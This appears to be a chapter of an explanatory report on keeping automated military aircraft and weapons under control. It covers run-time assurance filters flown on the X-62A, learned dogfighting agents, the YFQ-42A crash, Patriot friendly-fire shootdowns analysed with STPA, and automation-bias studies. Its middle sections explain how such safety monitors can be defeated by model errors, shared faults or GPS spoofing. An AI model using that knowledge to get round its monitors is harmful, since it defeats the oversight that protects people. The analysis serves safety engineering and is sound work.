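Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which also helped develop the system, puts the count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Both counts are undated, and parts of Lockheed Martin's text date from about 2019, so the total may now be higher. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. Twelve saves are consistent with that figure but are weak evidence for it, because a system that failed one time in ten would still have a 28 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. A count of saves also leaves out any aircraft that hit the ground with the system switched on.

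Crashes have continued since 2014, but those on public record do not show Auto GCAS failing at its task. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a pilot named LaCourse died in the same month as the first save, when the Air Force had only just begun the retrofit. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that an F-16C crashed in a field after partially losing power. Auto GCAS can pull an aircraft up but cannot restore its power. Under its requirements, it must not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose is too high relative to the airflow.

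### Control barrier functions on the X-62A

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane, the X-62A, apparently for the first time. They tested their filter, Guardrails, at 14 test points over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew the aircraft, and the researchers told the pilot to try to break the limits. The filter blended in the backup turn as the margin shrank.

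In the altitude test the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres). The pilot pushed up against the ceiling and later down against the floor, and the aircraft crossed neither. The backup's share of control never reached 100 per cent, so the pilot always kept some. This sharing made the aircraft bob gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the floor, as the two shares rose and fell. The researchers could have damped the motion by giving the backup more authority, but chose to leave more with the pilot. They also found that the filter began to act further above the floor than it needed to.

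In the border test, the pilot flew straight at a line on the map. The filter banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the line, then held almost full control for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll across it. In a harder test, the pilot descended towards the border and the floor to reach both at about the same time. The filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees, pulled between 1 and 3g, and kept it inside both limits. In the longest run, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes.

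The researchers report success on all 14 points, which is slightly generous. The aircraft stayed within the border, the floor and the ceiling, but its measured load exceeded the 4g limit by fractions of a g. The researchers had capped the commanded load instead of computing a safe set for the actual load, and the real actuators overshot the command in a way that their simple model did not predict. They could have avoided this with a small extra margin. It is still a useful example of how a mathematical guarantee can fall short when the aircraft differs a little from its equations.

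A failure would also have done no harm, because the floor was an imaginary line kilometres above the ground and the pilot could disengage the filter, as happened at the end of one test.

### From a human pilot to a learned controller

Singletary and colleagues designed the filter for AI controllers too, and the proof applies to them almost unchanged. The proof requires that the main controller's commands change without jumps as the aircraft's state changes. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but a program that switches between modes such as "attack" and "evade" may not.

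The flight evidence carries over less well to a network. A pilot can reverse the stick perhaps a few times a second, while a network can reverse its command at every computer time step. Such rapid reversals would excite the unmodelled actuator behaviour that caused the g-limit overshoots. A network trained over millions of simulated flights may also arrive at odd command sequences that no test pilot thought to try, and the five flights cannot have covered them.

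Some work comes closer to the example aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a filter to alter a neural network's commands so that a simulated X-62A would avoid colliding with another aircraft. The network had learned to fly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. In April 2026 the Air Force flew an outside supplier's AI agent on the real X-62A, with safety rules meant to keep it within limits that users set. Kohler describes the test in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but gives no results. A published flight result to match the one with the human pilot would strengthen the case more than further theory would.

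Learned agents had already flown the X-62A for years by then, under other safety arrangements. According to AFRL, they made 12 flights in December 2022, some fighting simulated opponents at long range and others dogfighting software opponents. The dogfighting agents came from the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 one of them flew against a human pilot in a real F-16. The programme made 21 test flights, during which its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the U.S. Air Force. They began with defensive manoeuvres, and by the end the X-62A and the F-16 were passing less than half a mile apart. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* gives the speed as 1,200 miles per hour.

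Nobody had proved these agents safe. A Pentagon programme update that DefenseScoop (2024) quotes describes the team as training and testing them to comply with safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods". The protection came in layers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flights of a neural network with a run-time assurance filter, lists what the X-62A provides:

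- The aircraft's simulation system confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle.
- Automatic "safety trips" switch off the experimental controller and restore the normal F-16 controls.
- A safety pilot sits on board as the last line of defence.

The analysis also restricted flights to clear weather. With such safety trips in place, AFRL could fly an agent, retrain it and fly it again within hours, much as the theory predicts.

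Two pilots were aboard during the dogfights and could switch the AI off, but AVweb reports that they never had to take over. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says that DARPA reported no violations of the training rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the win-loss record is classified. The flights are good evidence that learned agents can fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft without breaking the rules, at least over desert in friendly territory. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures, because there were only 21 flights and the engineers kept changing the software between them.

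The X-62A's agents also had an advantage they would not have in combat, because they received the opponent's position and motion as data and did not have to work them out from sensors (Search, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Search, an Air Force test pilot, expects working from real sensors to be harder, with radar receivers giving false warnings and infrared cameras losing the target against the sky. The Air Force has begun to test agents on live sensor data. In eight flights in April 2026, an agent used infrared data to make 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Earlier that year, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force's test pilots flew an agent that evades missiles, according to The Aviationist (2026).

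### Uncrewed combat aircraft and the crash of April 2026

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board. The two American types now in production, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The YFQ-44A's maker said that even its first test flight was semi-autonomous, with no one flying it by remote stick (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that a YFQ-42A later flew for more than four hours on commands from an operator on the ground. By November 2026 such aircraft were flying in formation and practising long-range air combat (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Both types have fired missiles at digital targets.

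On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president attributes the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Neither account describes the autopilot as a learned component, so the public evidence does not show that the crash was a failure of AI.

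The company and the Air Force reviewed the crash jointly and changed the software, and the type was flying again by 21 May. Its production contract followed on 17 June, ten weeks after the crash. Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response showed the service was right to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. He has a point, since a crash in an empty desert does far less harm than one over a town in wartime. But the benefit depends on how much engineers learn from the crash, and outsiders have little more than a sentence about its cause.

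### Where the assumptions fail

The crash bears directly on the first assumption of every proof in control theory, that the model of the aircraft is accurate. Suppose the example aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and its mechanism starts the pull-up 167 metres above the floor, based on a net upward acceleration of 30 m/s². If the aircraft is 10 per cent heavier than modelled and the wings can produce no more lift, the acceleration is only about 26 m/s². The aircraft then needs 190 metres to stop descending and goes 23 metres through the floor. A wrong centre of gravity may be worse, because the aircraft may no longer respond to its controls as expected.

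Run-time assurance protects against a faulty main controller only if the monitor does not make the same mistake. If the monitor and the autopilot take the aircraft's weight from the same calculation, an error in that calculation will make both wrong. A floor that is switched off for take-off and landing gives no protection shortly after take-off, when the YFQ-42A was lost.

Weather can also make the model wrong. The X-62A filter's equations ignored wind. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft heading straight for a border takes about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. A 20 m/s tailwind carries it about 370 metres closer in that time, so the border margin has to cover that distance.

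The assumption that sensors are accurate is the easiest one for an enemy to attack. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain map, according to AFRL. Any mechanism that enforces a border would rely on them too. When an enemy jams GPS, the aircraft has to estimate its position from its own accelerations. Systems that do this often drift by 0.8 nautical miles (about 1.5 kilometres) an hour or more, according to Search, so the border margin has to grow with every minute since the last satellite fix. Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming because the aircraft receives a false position and nothing prompts it to widen its margin.

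Auto GCAS checks its own inputs and stays off when it finds a failure in them. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation system might otherwise make the computer roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying off is sensible with a pilot in the cockpit, but on the example aircraft it would leave an unproven network in sole control, and an enemy could disable the protection by disrupting the navigation. The designers could have the aircraft climb instead, which it can do without knowing its position. Climbing keeps it off the ground but may expose it to air defences, and it would not stop the aircraft from crossing the border.

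The aircraft must also be able to fly its backup manoeuvre. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the wings must carry twice the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that stalls at 70 m/s with its wings level will stall at about 99 m/s in that turn, so it can't use the turn as a backup once it has slowed to 90 m/s. The X-62A filter did not control airspeed, and its equations left out changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues report rapid losses of speed in some tests, and suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the airflow. Engine failure or battle damage can also leave the computer simulating an escape that the aircraft can no longer make.

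Computing time is less of a problem than it used to be, but it still affects designs. The half-circle that the X-62A filter simulates lasts about 37 seconds at 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank. In steps of a fiftieth of a second, each prediction takes about 1,850 steps, and the computer must make many predictions a second. If a result is a tenth of a second late, the aircraft has moved 20 metres. Auto GCAS on the F-16 limits the computation by considering a single manoeuvre, while its companion system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Considering more manoeuvres gives the aircraft more freedom but takes longer. Predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they run, which faster processors do not fix.

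The last assumption is that one manoeuvre can satisfy all the limits. The X-62A tests support this for a border, a floor and a cap on g, all of which are fixed. An escort must also avoid the fighter it is escorting, which moves. If the escort is flying along a border on its right with the fighter close on its left, the only level turn away from the border leads into the fighter. A filter that checks both limits together would have kept the escort out of that gap. But if the fighter then moves closer, there may be no safe manoeuvre left, and the aircraft needs a ranking of the limits that its designers chose beforehand. They might decide that the escort should fly into a hillside rather than cross the border of a nuclear-armed state. That would be reasonable for an aircraft with nobody aboard, but it is a political decision that an engineer should not make.

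### Why the method cannot protect an ambulance

"Do not engage a protected object" looks at first like an easier rule than the altitude floor. Let $q$ be 1 if the object in the aircraft's sights is protected and 0 if it is not, and let $r$ be 1 if the aircraft releases a weapon. The rule is

$$r\,q = 0.$$

The backup is to hold fire, and the aircraft can do that at any moment before release, whatever its speed or the wind. The difficulty is $q$. The mechanism has only the recogniser's estimate of it, $\hat{q}$, so the rule that it can enforce is

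$$r\,\hat{q} = 0.$$

An engineer can prove that the aircraft will never fire at an object that its recogniser has labelled as protected. But if the recogniser labels an ambulance as a missile launcher, the safety mechanism will allow a command to fire at it, and the aircraft can hit the ambulance without violating the proven guarantee.

An altimeter also supplies only an estimate, but its error has a known bound that the designer can add to the margin. The designer has no such margin to add when the system must tell an ambulance from a launcher. The nearest equivalent is the recogniser's confidence score. A designer might forbid release below 99 per cent, but the score comes from the same network as the label, and a network can be very confident and wrong about something unlike its training pictures. An enemy can also search for disguises that make the network confident and wrong.

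A second recogniser helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each one mistakes an ambulance for a launcher once in 10,000 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 100 million times. If half of each one's errors came from a cause they share, such as camouflage netting missing from both sets of training pictures, both would be wrong about once in 20,000 times. Adding the second recogniser would then cut the error rate by a factor of two instead of 10,000. Even a perfect picture is sometimes not enough to classify a vehicle correctly, because a lorry full of wounded soldiers can look the same as a lorry full of armed ones.

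None of the flights described above tested this ability. The dogfighting agents received their opponent's position as data, the infrared tests used a training jet as the designated target, and the tests against digital targets involved no real vehicle to misidentify.

### Limits that a mechanism can enforce

Designers can still limit the damage that a mistaken recogniser does. They can keep the weapon's release circuit open, so that no command from the AI can fire it, unless several conditions hold that do not depend on recognising anything:

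- The aircraft and its aim point are inside a permitted area.
- The time is before a stated expiry.
- The aircraft has fired fewer than a set number of weapons.
- A commander's authorisation has arrived and is still valid.

Suppose a commander authorises two missiles for fifteen minutes over a stretch of open sea. The aircraft can make at most two wrong strikes, however badly the recogniser performs, and it can start none after the fifteen minutes. The mechanism can check the clock, the count and the authorisation without any model of how the aircraft flies. Checking the area depends on navigation, so when GPS is jammed the area's edges need the same growing margin as a border. A missile with its own seeker may also fly out of the area after a different target, so either the permitted area must contain everywhere the missile can reach, or the missile needs its own boundary.

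This is a strong reply to the claim that run-time assurance is useless for targeting, and it fits the Air Force's account of an aircraft that fires within limits set by a pilot. But the limits cap the harm rather than prevent it. The cap may be close to zero over open sea with no shipping, while over a town two missiles can hit two ambulances. How tight the limits have to be depends on how often the recogniser errs and on what is in the area, and neither comes from control theory. The commander's knowledge of the area also goes out of date. An ambulance travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in a fifteen-minute window, so the commander needs to know about the roads leading into the area too.

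## How do people lose control of automated weapons?

A commander who authorises a strike is part of a feedback loop, as a flight controller is. She receives reports, forms a picture of what is happening, gives an order and watches for its effect. The loop also includes the crew, the software, the rules of engagement and the headquarters that wrote them. People can lose control of a weapon even when its software works as specified and its crew acts as trained. In 2003 US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot air-defence missiles, and official inquiries recorded much of what the crews could and could not see.

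### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety depends on constraints on how the parts of a system behave and interact, and an accident happens when nobody enforces one of those constraints, whether or not any part has broken. Accident investigators have traditionally looked instead for a chain of failures, each causing the next, which often ends at an operator's mistake. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Leveson supervised, explains the model and applies it to one of the Patriot accidents.

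The analysis starts from a control structure, a hierarchy in which each level sends orders and limits down and receives feedback from below. For the example aircraft, a government sets the rules of engagement, an air headquarters assigns the area, the commander authorises weapon use, and the onboard software carries out the task. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a constraint to enforce, a means of acting, feedback, and a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. The flight computer's process model consists of equations, while the commander's is a set of beliefs about which mode the aircraft is in, what it is looking at and what it will do next. According to McCarthy, accidents most often happen when the process model does not match reality.

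Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), applies the same ideas before an accident. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the control structure. They take each control action in turn, ask how it could be unsafe, and look for the causes. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for the commander's order to abort an attack:

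| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give an action that safety requires | The commander does not abort, because her screen still labels an ambulance as a launcher |
| The controller gives an action that creates a hazard | She aborts an attack on a real launcher that is about to fire at the fighter |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The abort reaches the missile when it can no longer turn away |
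| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | She lifts a hold on firing before the ambulance has left the area |

An analyst turns each entry into a constraint, such as a deadline for an abort to reach the missile. A search for broken parts could miss all four examples, because they can all happen without any part breaking. But STPA lists only the scenarios that the analysts think of. It also does not estimate how likely any of them is, so a certifying authority that wants a probability has to get it elsewhere.

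### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq while a Patriot crew on the ground watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. Their equipment sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen. The official account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

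The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A friendly aircraft that descended without answering the IFF challenge could meet them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Several people also lacked feedback that might have corrected their picture:

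| Who | What they did not know | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Their IFF was not answering | Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning |
| Patriot crew | Whether the aircraft would answer an unencrypted IFF challenge | Nobody had loaded the codes for that mode into the battery's equipment |
| Patriot crew | What other units could see in the same airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |

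The missing codes may have made no difference that night. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not respond, and a set without power would probably not have answered any challenge. The wider air picture was more valuable because it did not depend on the Tornado's equipment, but the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring unit.

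The board considered the Tornado crew's instructions for flying without IFF misleading, but the crew would have used them only if they had known that their IFF had failed. The Patriot crew followed its rules for self-defence. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

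The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between classification and destruction, though the official summary does not give this figure. But waiting would have looked reckless to people who believed that a missile was about to hit them, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system but not to recognise false alarms.

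False alarms were likely to matter in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. If just one friendly sortie in 10,000 looked like a missile to the computer, there would be about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the alarms would be false. The two mistaken shootings in the actual war amounted to only about one in 20,000 sorties, but they were two of just 11 engagements. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the board judged it a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

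### The Navy jet

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by adding a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed within two weeks. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the crews after the accidents.

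On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at any track the computer has classified as a ballistic missile. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot in the rush. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

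According to Central Command, however, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each one's mistaken report made the other two more confident. If Hawley is right, the director needed a display that made the batteries' mode obvious and an order that could not be mistaken for permission to fire, whereas under Central Command's account the staff needed a source of information that did not share the batteries' error.

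Hawley's account fits STPA closely. The director's process model had the wrong mode in it, so the director gave an order that was safe in the assumed mode but lethal in the actual one. The crew still had one chance to recover, because Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought that was unfair. The evidence was much less clear to a crew that believed a missile was coming than to people who already knew the outcome.

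The same kind of missing feedback contributed to another accident 21 years later. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the ship passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working at the time. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that faults in the IFF and the data link had lasted for weeks and that the strike group had done essentially nothing about the IFF.

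In this case a human decided to fire, but human control could not make up for feedback that never arrived. Navy investigators judged that the captain had the means to understand and reduce the problems and that his decision was wrong given the information available. They also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group whose aircraft it was supposed to protect. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that the crew did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

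### Controllability, observability and delay

Control theory has precise terms for what the Patriot crews lacked. A system is observable if a controller can work out its full state from its measurements and past commands over some finite time. For example, a controller that repeatedly measures the position of a car on a straight road can also work out the car's speed. If it measures only speed, it can never work out where the car is, because a car a kilometre further along at the same speed would produce identical readings.

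On the Patriot crew's screen, too, a Tornado with a failed IFF looked the same as an anti-radiation missile, however closely the crew studied the symbol. They could probably have told the two apart later, when the Tornado's path changed, or immediately if another unit had reported a pair of friendly aircraft coming home. A commander therefore needs measurements that distinguish a lawful target from a protected one before she has to act. If the example aircraft sent the recogniser's label without the picture, she would have nothing to check the label against.

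A system is controllable if some sequence of commands can take it from any state to any other in finite time. A commander needs only to have, in any state that may arise, an order that leads to an acceptable outcome, and to know what that order will do. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement already under way. A missile with no data link has none after release. The director in the F/A-18 case had an acceptable order available, since leaving the launchers on standby would have kept them safe, but chose another without knowing its effect.

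Delay weakens both properties. Suppose a remote operator tries to remove an error $x$, such as the aircraft's distance from its assigned track, by correcting it at a rate $k$ times the error on her screen. If the screen and the radio link together are $\tau$ seconds behind, then

$$\dot{x}(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau),$$

and the error dies away only if $k\tau < \pi/2$. With a delay of two seconds, $k$ must stay below about 0.79 per second. With ten seconds it must stay below 0.16. A stronger correction makes the aircraft swing back and forth across the track in ever wider arcs, because the operator is always correcting an error that has already changed. A commander on a slow link can therefore assign a height or a route, but she should leave the rapid corrections to the aircraft.

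A decision to fire is different because it cannot be corrected once the missile has hit. Here, delay uses up time the commander could have used to look, think or change her mind.

### A time budget for the example aircraft

Suppose the example aircraft detects a vehicle 20 kilometres ahead and flies towards it at 200 m/s. It has to release its missile no closer than 8 kilometres, to stay out of reach of the weapons it expects there. The time left for the commander's judgement is

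$$T_{\text{judge}} = \frac{R_{\text{detect}} - R_{\text{release}}}{V} - \sum_i \tau_i,$$

where the $R$ terms are the two distances, $V$ is the aircraft's speed and the $\tau_i$ are all the other delays before release. The flight from 20 to 8 kilometres takes 60 seconds. Assume that the recogniser needs six seconds to settle on a label and the link two seconds to deliver it. The commander needs eight seconds to turn from other work and take in the request, her approval takes one second to arrive, and the aircraft needs three to check the weapon and release it. Those delays add up to 20 seconds, which leaves 40.

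The missile then flies for 20 seconds at an average of 400 m/s. To miss the vehicle by 240 metres with a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s², it has to start turning four seconds before impact. The commander takes three seconds to react to what she sees, and her abort order takes another two seconds to reach the missile through the aircraft.

| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft detects the vehicle |
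| 8 | The picture and the label "launcher" reach the commander |
| 16 | She begins to judge the request |
| 56 | Last moment to approve |
| 60 | The aircraft releases the missile |
| 69 | Last event on the ground that could still lead to an abort |
| 74 | Last moment to order an abort |
| 76 | The missile must begin to turn away |
| 80 | Impact |

The commander can order an abort until six seconds before impact, but only in response to something that happened at least 11 seconds before impact. If medics carry a stretcher out of the vehicle at second 72, she will see it at second 74 and react at second 77, three seconds too late.

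The fixed delays also make her time for judgement very sensitive to the detection range. If haze cuts that range from 20 kilometres to 14, the flight to the release point takes 30 seconds instead of 60, but her time for judgement falls from 40 seconds to ten. At 12 kilometres she has none. More targets also reduce the time she has for each one. Even at 20 kilometres, if two aircraft send her six requests at once, she has less than seven seconds for each.

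Designers have to decide what the system does when the commander's time to respond runs out. If the operator does nothing, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode. For an uncrewed aircraft, holding fire is usually the better default, though the aircraft may be lost and the fighter left exposed. Designers face the same choice after the missile is released. They could make it turn away unless it keeps receiving the commander's consent, which would preserve her control but let an enemy defeat every missile by jamming the link. An abort is also safe only if the missile has somewhere harmless to go, and in a town there may be a school 240 metres to one side.

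### Do people defer to machines?

The time budget assumes that the commander uses her 40 seconds to judge. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is better than one's own judgement. Either can kill people. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates the danger of aversion with the case of USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system.

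The largest experiment on military tasks, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 1,000 civilian adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser made a recommendation after they answered, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

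People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know.

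The curve is plausible, but a changed answer is weak evidence of bias. People averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who may know better.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also under 26 and had attended university. The paper's summary tables show that the cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time and the civilians 23 per cent, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the civilians. In the easier rounds, where people could find the right answer by looking carefully, the civilians followed wrong AI advice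 in 9 per cent of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have made the cadets' trust better calibrated. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets had less reason to change their minds, because they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians got 52 per cent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the civilians barely distinguished between them, which is better evidence of calibration. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military at present.

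*Black Box Warfare* (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*) tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. It found strong algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the AI's advice, rather than the automation bias that is usually feared. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and features that explained the AI's advice reduced it. Such explanations can save lives by persuading a reluctant soldier to accept a correct warning, but they can also lead to deaths if they persuade him to accept a false target.

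These results are consistent with what happened with Patriot, whose crews had learned over years to trust the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that training and doctrine can build automation bias into an organisation. For example, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

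A short experiment also cannot reproduce a long, quiet watch. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas the general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better machines may make crews even less prepared for that minute. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the example aircraft's recogniser mislabels one vehicle in 10,000 and its commander reviews 20 a day, she will see a mistake about once in 500 days and have almost no practice at catching one. Exercises could insert false targets to keep her alert, and since 2003 the Army has added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training. But Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in operational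 tests, particularly when events depart from the script.

### Supervision and earlier control

Critics conclude from such evidence that human supervisors come to approve the machine's choices without scrutiny. In an April 2026 policy paper, the US advocacy group ARI argues that automation bias, short decision windows and machine speed will make supervision by a human on the loop fail in realistic conditions. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages a target, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems.

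A five-second minimum would rule out the most obvious cases of sham human control, but it would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and received nothing in that time to show that they were wrong. The exclusion would probably cover Patriot anyway. A rule about information might do more good than one about time. It could forbid an engagement unless the operator has at least one source of identification that does not come from the weapon's own classifier.

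Hawley also thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. If the crew is poorly trained, he considers the weapon fully automatic in practice. Yet he does not oppose automation, because human operators could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, which will help only if the operators have the skill and information they need.

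The reply to the rubber-stamping argument is that people can exercise control earlier, when they have hours instead of seconds to decide. They can choose what type of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what rules. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) divides human authority among designers who write the system's basic logic, commanders who set the mission's limits, and supervisors who can override the system during the operation.

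Early choices can reduce risk by a large factor. Suppose 160 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, the example aircraft examines every one, and its recogniser mistakes one in 10,000 for a launcher. In a fifteen-minute mission, the aircraft examines 40 vehicles, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.004. If a commander sends aircraft with the same recogniser over ten similar roads for a whole day, they examine 38,400 vehicles and make about four mistakes.

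Patriot shows that control exercised in advance can also fail. The board of inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, and air routes that took no account of where the batteries were. People had settled nearly all of these before the crew's shift that night. They had time to think, but they still used broad criteria and prepared for a generic threat instead of the war the crew would be fighting. Rules that vary by target type are weak because the classifier they are meant to check also determines which rule applies. A headquarters could sensibly allow automatic fire at missiles and require human approval for aircraft, but the Tornado would have fallen under the missile rule because the computer had classified it as a missile.

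Early and late control therefore have to make up for each other's weaknesses. Limits on area and duration reduce how many mistakes can reach the commander, and her final check can catch some changes that nobody foresaw. Annett and Giordano would also keep late control. They would give software more latitude in sorting intelligence, but they insist on immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets, and they accept the delay this causes.

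### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase in 2018 with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

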